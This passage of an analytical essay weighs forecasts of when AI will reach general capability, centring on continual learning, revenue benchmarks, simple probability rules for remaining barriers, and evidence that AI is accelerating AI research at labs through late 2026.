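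The philosopher Tim Maudlin also refuses to judge by behaviour alone, but he gives a better reason. He wrote at Daily Nous that we infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they have brains like ours, just as we trust that something in a grocery store is fruit until we learn that people have been making convincing imitations. His objection is about what intelligence is, so it doesn't help an employer judge whether a machine can do a job, which is what Patel and Amodei disagree about.

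### Patel's defence of shifting goalposts

Patel's own answer to the first of the three questions counts against him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He made a similar admission to Amodei in February 2026. Amodei had predicted three years earlier that a model would soon be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but said he had expected such a system to also automate large parts of white-collar work.

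He draws a general defence of moving the goalposts from these mistakes. He had thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough for AGI. Researchers solved all three, yet AI hasn't automated most knowledge work. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he realised, and that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified".

Patel has moved the goalposts less than this suggests. In December he defined AGI as a system that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge work jobs, so the goal is to automate those jobs. He keeps changing his diagnosis of why AI can't yet do them. A mechanic who replaces the battery, finds that the car still won't start and then checks the fuel pump hasn't changed her idea of a working car. Patel would be moving the goalposts if he saw AI doing 95 percent of knowledge work jobs and then asked for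 something else.

Continual learning does well on the second question, because Patel ran into the problem with his podcast tools before he named it as the bottleneck. Researchers have also studied forgetting in neural networks since the late 1980s, so he didn't invent the subject to keep AGI out of reach. But people have come to treat it as more important. Patel acknowledged to Amodei that people weren't talking about continual learning a couple of years earlier, and that they took it up when they wondered why such capable models weren't more useful.

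Patel gives an example of the kind of failure he means. At a dinner, a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel argues that the lab prepares its slides in its own way, and that the biologist does a hundred other small tasks that are just as specific and change from day to day. He says nobody will build a training program for each of them, whereas a new colleague would pick them up.

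But the gap between test scores and usefulness may have causes other than a lack of continual learning, and Patel offers one in the same essay. In many kinds of knowledge work, the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the median person on a test may add much less than its score would lead people to expect, even if it learns perfectly well. Amodei blamed part of the delay on unreliable computer use. He thought models had to master computer use before they could take on a job like Patel's video editing.

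Amodei also blames the time companies take to adopt anything new. A large firm has to get a product past its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to explain the purchase to managers two levels down. Patel calls this "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee is harder to assess than a copy of a proven model and can't read all the company's messages in minutes. He had already denied, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025, that stodgy management was why large companies weren't transforming their work with AI.

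Patel's comparison is persuasive for a machine that could do everything an employee does, and less persuasive for today's models. A company knows how to supervise a person, but it has to redesign the work around a system that is excellent at some parts of a job and hopeless at others. Slow adoption and missing abilities therefore reinforce each other, and it is hard to say how much of the delay continual learning would remove.

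On the third question, Patel's stated test for continual learning is the AI video editor with six months' experience, but he has also said that passing it wouldn't convince him that AGI had arrived. He expects the laboratories to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and expects to say then that they also need "X, Y, and Z thing". Giving this warning in advance is honest, but it weakens his case. If continual learning is one of several missing abilities, its arrival will be weaker evidence about the date of AGI than his emphasis on it suggests.

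### Revenue as a fixed goal

Patel uses revenue to check whether the goal has been reached, since companies would pay an enormous amount for a machine that could do most jobs. Critics can't easily redefine this measure after the fact. Several people have named figures in advance.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates the revenue from automating all remote work. Wages make up about 60 percent of the US economy, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so he multiplies by four to get $30 trillion, then reduces this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize with him, said a lower revenue figure would change his mind about how far off AGI is.

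| Person | Annual AI revenue | What he says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Hundreds of billions by 2030 | Likely, but without AGI |
| Besiroglu | $500 billion | Would change his forecast a lot |
| Amodei | Trillions before 2030 | Hard to imagine otherwise |
| Erdil | $20 trillion | Full automation of remote work |

In December 2025 Patel wrote that the AI labs' revenue was ten thousand times too low for AGI, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He overstated the gap. By Amodei's account, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, which is one two-thousandth of Erdil's figure. Including the other companies would narrow the gap further.

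Patel's broader point holds even on a very generous assumption about 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, and another such year would take it to $100 billion by the end of December, though Amodei expected growth to slow somewhat. Besiroglu said in 2025 that revenue on the scale of $100 billion wouldn't be a huge surprise to him, and it would still be only half a percent of $20 trillion.

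The growth rate is more favourable to the optimists. Annual revenue would rise from $10 billion to $20 trillion in a little over three years if it kept growing tenfold a year, in about seven years if it tripled each year, and in eleven if it doubled. Erdil mainly argues that such growth doesn't last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but its growth slowed by a factor of ten after the crash of 2000. His median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, though he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten.

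In Patel's summary, models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the first half. On the second, Amodei estimated in February that AI coding tools were speeding up overall progress by 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. That speedup is modest for models that were writing most of Anthropic's code, but it had at least tripled in half a year. Patel gives no numbers for either camp's predictions, so his summary is hard to test more precisely.

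Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability. If competition drives the price of a task from $50 to 50 cents, AI could do all of that work while AI companies earn a hundredth of what people used to. Low revenue would then reflect cheap labour more than missing abilities. Chen and colleagues reject profitability as a test altogether, because it may result from intelligence but is not part of it. That is reasonable for their question, but Patel is asking whether machines can replace workers, and it would be odd to answer that without considering what employers are willing to pay.

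### The opposite induction

Patel told Amodei why he expected further gaps. People identified continual learning as the missing piece only when capable models turned out less useful than expected. Once researchers supply it, people may notice something else that human workers do and models can't. Past experience suggests this will keep happening.

Patel makes the opposite induction from the same history that Amodei uses in his argument from past barriers, by focusing on what came after each barrier fell. Critics thought models couldn't reason, and then models learned to reason. An optimist infers that the next missing ability will arrive too, while Patel infers that its arrival will reveal another missing ability.

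The optimist and Patel can both be right. Laplace's rule, which gave a probability of 0.80 that the next barrier will fall after three out of three have fallen, can also estimate the chance that the next barrier is the last. None of the three was the last, so the chance is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.20. With eight past barriers, the chances are 0.90 that the next one will fall and 0.10 that it is the last. Counting more fallen barriers therefore strengthens both the optimist's case that continual learning will be solved and Patel's case that solving it won't be enough.

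The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how many barriers remain, including continual learning. After three that weren't the last,

probability that at most *k* barriers remain = *k* / (*k* + 4)

There is a 20 percent chance that only one barrier remains, and a 50 percent chance that four or fewer do. This calculation depends on what counts as one barrier, which is hard to decide, so it shows only that the two inductions are compatible and can't be used to predict a date.

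The opposite induction also has a weakness. Until AGI arrives, every barrier that falls will turn out not to have been the last, so the record would look the same whether AGI were a day or twenty years away. Patel's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that continual learning is the last gap, but it gives little reason to believe that many others remain.

Amodei answered first with his account of earlier barriers that had dissolved, which he considered the stronger pattern. He then said he thought models might be able to do the whole job of software engineering within a year or two. Patel asked whether that included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem, and Amodei said it did. Patel replied that this would be "AGI-complete", meaning that anything able to do it could do everything else too.

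His second answer is better because it makes the argument testable. People can always add to a list of missing abilities, but they can check whether a model does a whole job. If an employer can hand all of a software engineer's work to a model, the model has the abilities that work requires. If models write all the code and companies still need the engineers, Patel can identify the next gap by looking at what the engineers are doing.

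### How many abilities are left

In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Ege Erdil asked how many core abilities AI would need to transform the economy, and how many it had gained in the past 10 or 15 years. Besiroglu answered that AI had learned to play complex games between about 2015 and 2020, then to use language well, and then perhaps to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics. That is about one large ability every three years.

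Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need to learn to stay coherent over long projects, act independently, and understand images, sound and text together as people do. At one ability every three years, AI would gain all three in nine years, by 2034. Erdil didn't expect a machine to do literally everything a remote worker does until around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

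They expect a slower pace mainly because of limits on computing power. The largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, or about a thousandfold for each new ability. Besiroglu thought three or four more orders of magnitude might be possible before data centres and power plants consumed a substantial part of the world's output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for only one more ability.

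Patel objected that recent abilities had needed much less computing power. Turning a pre-trained model into ChatGPT added about one percent to the total, and reasoning also took a small fraction of it. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only once everything they depend on is in place. In 2015 nobody could have trained a reasoning model, because nobody had the chips, the trillions of tokens of text or the pre-trained model to start from. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess without human examples, had once looked like a foundation for general intelligence too, but attempts to extend it to mathematics hadn't worked well.

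Besiroglu is right that easy last steps can hide how much work came before them. But that earlier work is now done, and it is unclear how much further progress it will support. His count also depends on how abilities are grouped, as does the optimist's list of barriers. He treats reasoning, code and mathematics as one ability but long projects and independent action as two, although a model that can manage one of those two can probably manage much of the other. Counting them as one would bring the forecast forward by three years.

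Progress has also been faster than they expected on at least one of their tests. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model could finish an arbitrary new video game that its training data didn't cover. At the time, Claude could explain how to get through a cave in Pokémon Red but still get stuck there for 48 hours. Seventeen months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games are much smaller than most commercial ones, so this only partly meets Besiroglu's test.

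If the opposite induction is right, a further gap should appear as continual learning gets closer, and Patel may already have identified it. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he discussed sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example, and considered whether larger models would solve the problem. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a leading model about 5 trillion weights, so one or two more tenfold increases in size might seem enough.

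Patel's answer comes from the scaling laws themselves. In the version that DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla, a model's prediction error has separate terms for the number of weights, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

error = constant + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

When developers divide computing power optimally between model size and data, the size term is 0.28 / 0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its original value without raising the total error. That would allow the amount of data, *D*, to fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would therefore need more than a tenth of the data, whereas a twenty-year-old has heard less than a thousandth as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. Adding weights can't change the exponents,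 though a better learning method could.

Sample efficiency is not a new concern, however. Lake and colleagues made the same complaint in 2015 under another name, and a model would need to overcome much the same weakness to learn a job from a few months of one person's feedback. Long-term memory, continual learning and sample efficiency may be three aspects of one problem. If so, the opposite induction overcounts the barriers by treating each name as a separate one, and a solution to continual learning good enough to satisfy Patel would also close part of the next gap.

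## How long a new method would take, if one is needed

Critics often argue that continual learning needs a method nobody has found yet, so AGI must be decades away. Scott Alexander thinks that even if they are right about the method, they haven't shown that finding it will take long.

### Alexander's estimate

In his May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. All chatbots share a recent common ancestor with each other and only a distant one with most other neural networks. A critic who says AGI needs a new method should therefore say how far back it would branch off. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning (training networks with many layers). By his account, LeCun would keep deep learning but not language models, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

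To turn the size of the missing advance into a waiting time, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. It follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a method's lifetime, and it gives Sevilla and Erdil's formula for barriers, turned round to show the chance of lasting. If a method is *a* years old, then

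chance that it lasts at least *t* more years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

Language models are nine years old, counting from the invention of the transformer in 2017. If we are equally likely to be at any point in their lifetime, there is a 75 percent chance that they are at most three quarters of the way through it and will last at least three more years. So there is a 25 percent chance that an equally large advance arrives within three years. In general, for a technology that is *a* years old, the median wait for such an advance is *a* years, and there is a 25 percent chance that it arrives within *a*/3 years.

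Alexander works this out for language models and for deep learning. The table extends it to other advances he lists, using his dates.

| Latest advance of a given size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 43% |
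| Transformers and language models, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 5% |

How long a new method would take depends heavily on the size of the advance needed. Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which gives even odds within two years. Someone who thinks it needs an advance as large as deep learning would expect to wait sixteen years.

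The formula is a good reason not to feel sure that AGI is far away, but it doesn't give much reason to expect AGI soon. Even for an advance as large as the language model, it gives a 25 percent chance by 2029, which is too high to ignore. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI on their own have similar dates in mind. But the formula also gives a 75 percent chance that the wait is longer than three years, and a 10 percent chance that it is longer than 81.

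### Dates, intervals and delays

People usually recognise a large advance only afterwards. Someone applying the formula in 2019 might well have missed the 2017 transformer, counted nine years from 2010, and predicted another nine-year wait. The paper that makes continual learning work may also already exist. Recent advances also look bigger than they will later, which biases the estimate in the other direction. Three of the six advances on Alexander's list date from the last nine years, and a list written in 2050 might leave some of them out.

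The formula also uses only the time since the latest advance. Alexander's full list has four large advances in roughly 70 years (neural networks, networks with several layers, deep learning and transformers), or about one every 18 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 15 percent. Counting only from 2010, there were two in 16 years, which gives a chance of 31 percent. His 25 percent falls between the two, so his conclusion doesn't depend much on using a single interval.

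A more serious problem is that the next large advance might not make continual learning work. If only half of such advances would, the chance of getting one that does within three years falls to about one in eight. But researchers can choose what to work on, and far more of them care about continual learning now than before 2025.

Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easy ideas first. He answers that fields also gain researchers over time, so the time between advances tends to stay about the same, and that AI has grown unusually fast. Patel's June 2025 essay contains a reason to doubt that this will continue. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, and he argues that limits on chips, electricity and money will end this growth around 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the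 chance of reaching AGI in any given year would drop sharply.

The formula predicts when someone will have the idea, so we have to add the time needed to put it to use. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years. Alexander replies that most of this time went into building bigger models, and that laboratories now have the chips to train a new kind of model at full size almost immediately. A similar reply applies to the two years between GPT-4 and o1, which Patel cites as evidence of slowness. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI spent most of that time having the idea and committing to it, and only about four months turning a method it knew to work into a finished one. Adding four months barely changes Alexander's estimate, while adding two years moves the 25 percent point from three years to five.

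Alexander's last argument is that laboratories already have proposals for new methods. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try these, after which progress will resume at the old rate. He also says that laboratories won't risk a new method while the current one is still improving. This could delay continual learning, because models could keep getting better at mathematics for years without it.

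The proposals look less ready than he suggests. Transformer describes two from Google. Titans, published in December 2024, attaches to a frozen model a small memory network that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new lessons don't immediately overwrite old ones. Google used this principle to build a model called HOPE, which beat standard transformers on several tests. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't show whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings.

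Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Nested Learning, said the method might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes a model forget a little less. He wants a system that collects its own training data and identifies for itself the problem it faces, and he says nobody has demonstrated one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful and said the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, though even that would probably take more than a few months.

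### AI that does AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that past intervals are a bad guide because AI will soon do the research. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. The two expected AI to become competent at long computer tasks within about a year of each other. They disagreed about what would happen next, which Kokotajlo described roughly as follows:

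1. AI takes over the programming in AI research, so laboratories find better algorithms faster.
2. It then takes over the rest of the research, and progress speeds up again.
3. Ideas that would have taken people years arrive within months.
4. One of those ideas is a good method for continual learning.

In a later comment, he supposed that the remaining work would take 5 to 15 years at the human pace and said automation might compress it into 1 to 3, a fivefold speed-up. A speed-up that keeps growing shortens the wait more than one might expect. Suppose a method is nine years away at the old pace, and research runs at twice that pace this year, four times next year and eight times the year after. The first two years then complete six years' worth of work, and the remaining three years' worth takes four and a half months.

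Patel rejected this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that automated researchers would solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century while "not having the basic learning capabilities that children have". He compared running a million copies of these researchers to a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He also thought the laboratories' spending showed that they didn't believe the argument, because a company about to automate its best researchers would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

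Kokotajlo answered that the AI only has to speed up the usual research process, by writing all the code, analysing results and suggesting which experiment to run next. Ryan Greenblatt had already predicted that AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. He expected it to make up for slow learning by methods such as building its own practice environments and learning from far more data than any person sees.

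Researchers can study an ability they don't have, just as an engineer can build an infrared camera without being able to see infrared light. Patel's reply is stronger as a claim about how research works. A scientist gradually comes to understand a problem by working on it for years, and Steven Byrnes argues that models with frozen weights can't do this. The question is then whether the missing method will come from that kind of understanding or from trying thousands of ideas and keeping the ones that score well.

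AI researchers could try thousands of ideas without spending six months on each test, because they could simulate six months on the job in less than a day. A person's reading, writing and thinking over six months comes to about 7 million tokens, and a model that processes a hundred tokens a second would get through them in 19 hours. Researchers couldn't simulate the reactions of a real boss or audience this way.

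### How far the automation has gone

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact figure may be biased, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise in six months.

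Knowing which work is worth doing is a different skill from leading it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test closer to that skill. Claude had to choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions, and its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These figures probably overstate Claude's judgment somewhat, because difficult moments are where a second opinion is most likely to help.

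The most influential estimate came from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the most aggressive assumptions, which were those of their co-author Kokotajlo.

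If the search for new methods sped up by the same factor, Alexander's three years would become 21 months and his nine-year median would become a little over five years. Such a speedup is far from certain. METR measured overall progress at one company, and much of that progress could consist of small improvements to the existing method, which could come faster without a new method arriving any sooner.

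Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, so AI would account for less of it. He also notes that METR's finding concerns only AI research. People with long timelines often agree that AI will automate AI research but expect progress in other fields to depend on collecting data there. The same need could slow continual learning even after someone finds a good algorithm, because developers would still have to check that it works in real offices.

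Retraining also takes time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August forecast by Kokotajlo and two colleagues, added the need to train a new model before a better algorithm can have its full effect. This made very fast acceleration less likely. The same forecast contains a simple way to estimate when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. It assumes that the speed-up AI gives to programmers, minus one, doubles every 5 months. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the required one at 20:

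months to wait = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

That points to May 2028. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure for the current speed-up, and starting from there the wait is 44 months, until the spring of 2030. So the forecast shifts by two years depending on how much one thinks AI helps programmers today.

### What the forecasters said, and what they say now

These forecasts concern slightly different things, so the table gives the event each person had in mind.

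| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Revised earlier |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50 percent chance of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028 | Now expects faster progress |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI in about a decade | Too early to judge |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met by Patel's standard |
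| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of solving it within one to two years | Open until February 2028 |

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction, and it has less than four weeks left to run. His forecast is hard to score exactly because he didn't define "satisfying". If it means that an AI employee is much better after six months than on its first day, he was too optimistic. In his defense, he could point out that models now learn unfamiliar games within their context windows, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

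In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, because he thinks automated AI research will fit a great deal of progress into a single year. He had called essentially the same argument very implausible eleven months before. He says he changed his mind after debating the question and watching AI's progress in areas where a computer can check the answers.

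Patel still thinks continual learning is important. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. But he now expects people or AI to supply those abilities sooner. An AI that matches the best experts in every field would have to learn a new job as well as they do, so his date of 2032 now looks late by his own reasoning.

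Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In June 2025 he expected AI to outdo the best programmers by early 2028. His median for a similar milestone later slipped to late 2029, and in April 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November he and his colleagues thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Shifts of more than a year within eighteen months suggest that the exact dates are not very reliable.

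Other forecasters have moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for AI that could do everything a remote worker does.

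There is also some evidence about forecasts of learning within the context window. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, checked ten predictions from January and found that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. One prediction was that AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old, using only general-purpose software. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The blog uses games to test whether an AI can experiment and improve over several hours. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests, which requires months of dealing with real people.

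### What laboratories had released by December 2026

In December 2025, Patel predicted that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 and call it continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. The products of 2026 mostly improve how systems handle text. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write that memory features and in-context learning are already widely used, while changing a model's weights after release is still being researched.

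Cursor Tab and Google's Vertex AI are both commercial products that change weights. Transformer reports that Vertex AI lets businesses adapt Gemini with small sets of extra weights. But adapting a model to a business once is different from having it learn from each day's work.

At New York University, Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and two colleagues developed a way for a robot's world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, to adjust while the robot is planning. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) gives the example of an object that turns out to be lighter than predicted. LeCun favours this kind of alternative to language models, so at least one of the existing proposals comes from the critics.

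Jiajun Fan and colleagues' work on models that edit their own weights caused more excitement. Downes thought people might one day cite it as a major turning point, and quoted its claim that the separation between training and use is "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the researchers chose the main test in advance and that a second, independent editing session also produced a significant gain. But the model had its own graded answers to study, which most jobs don't provide.
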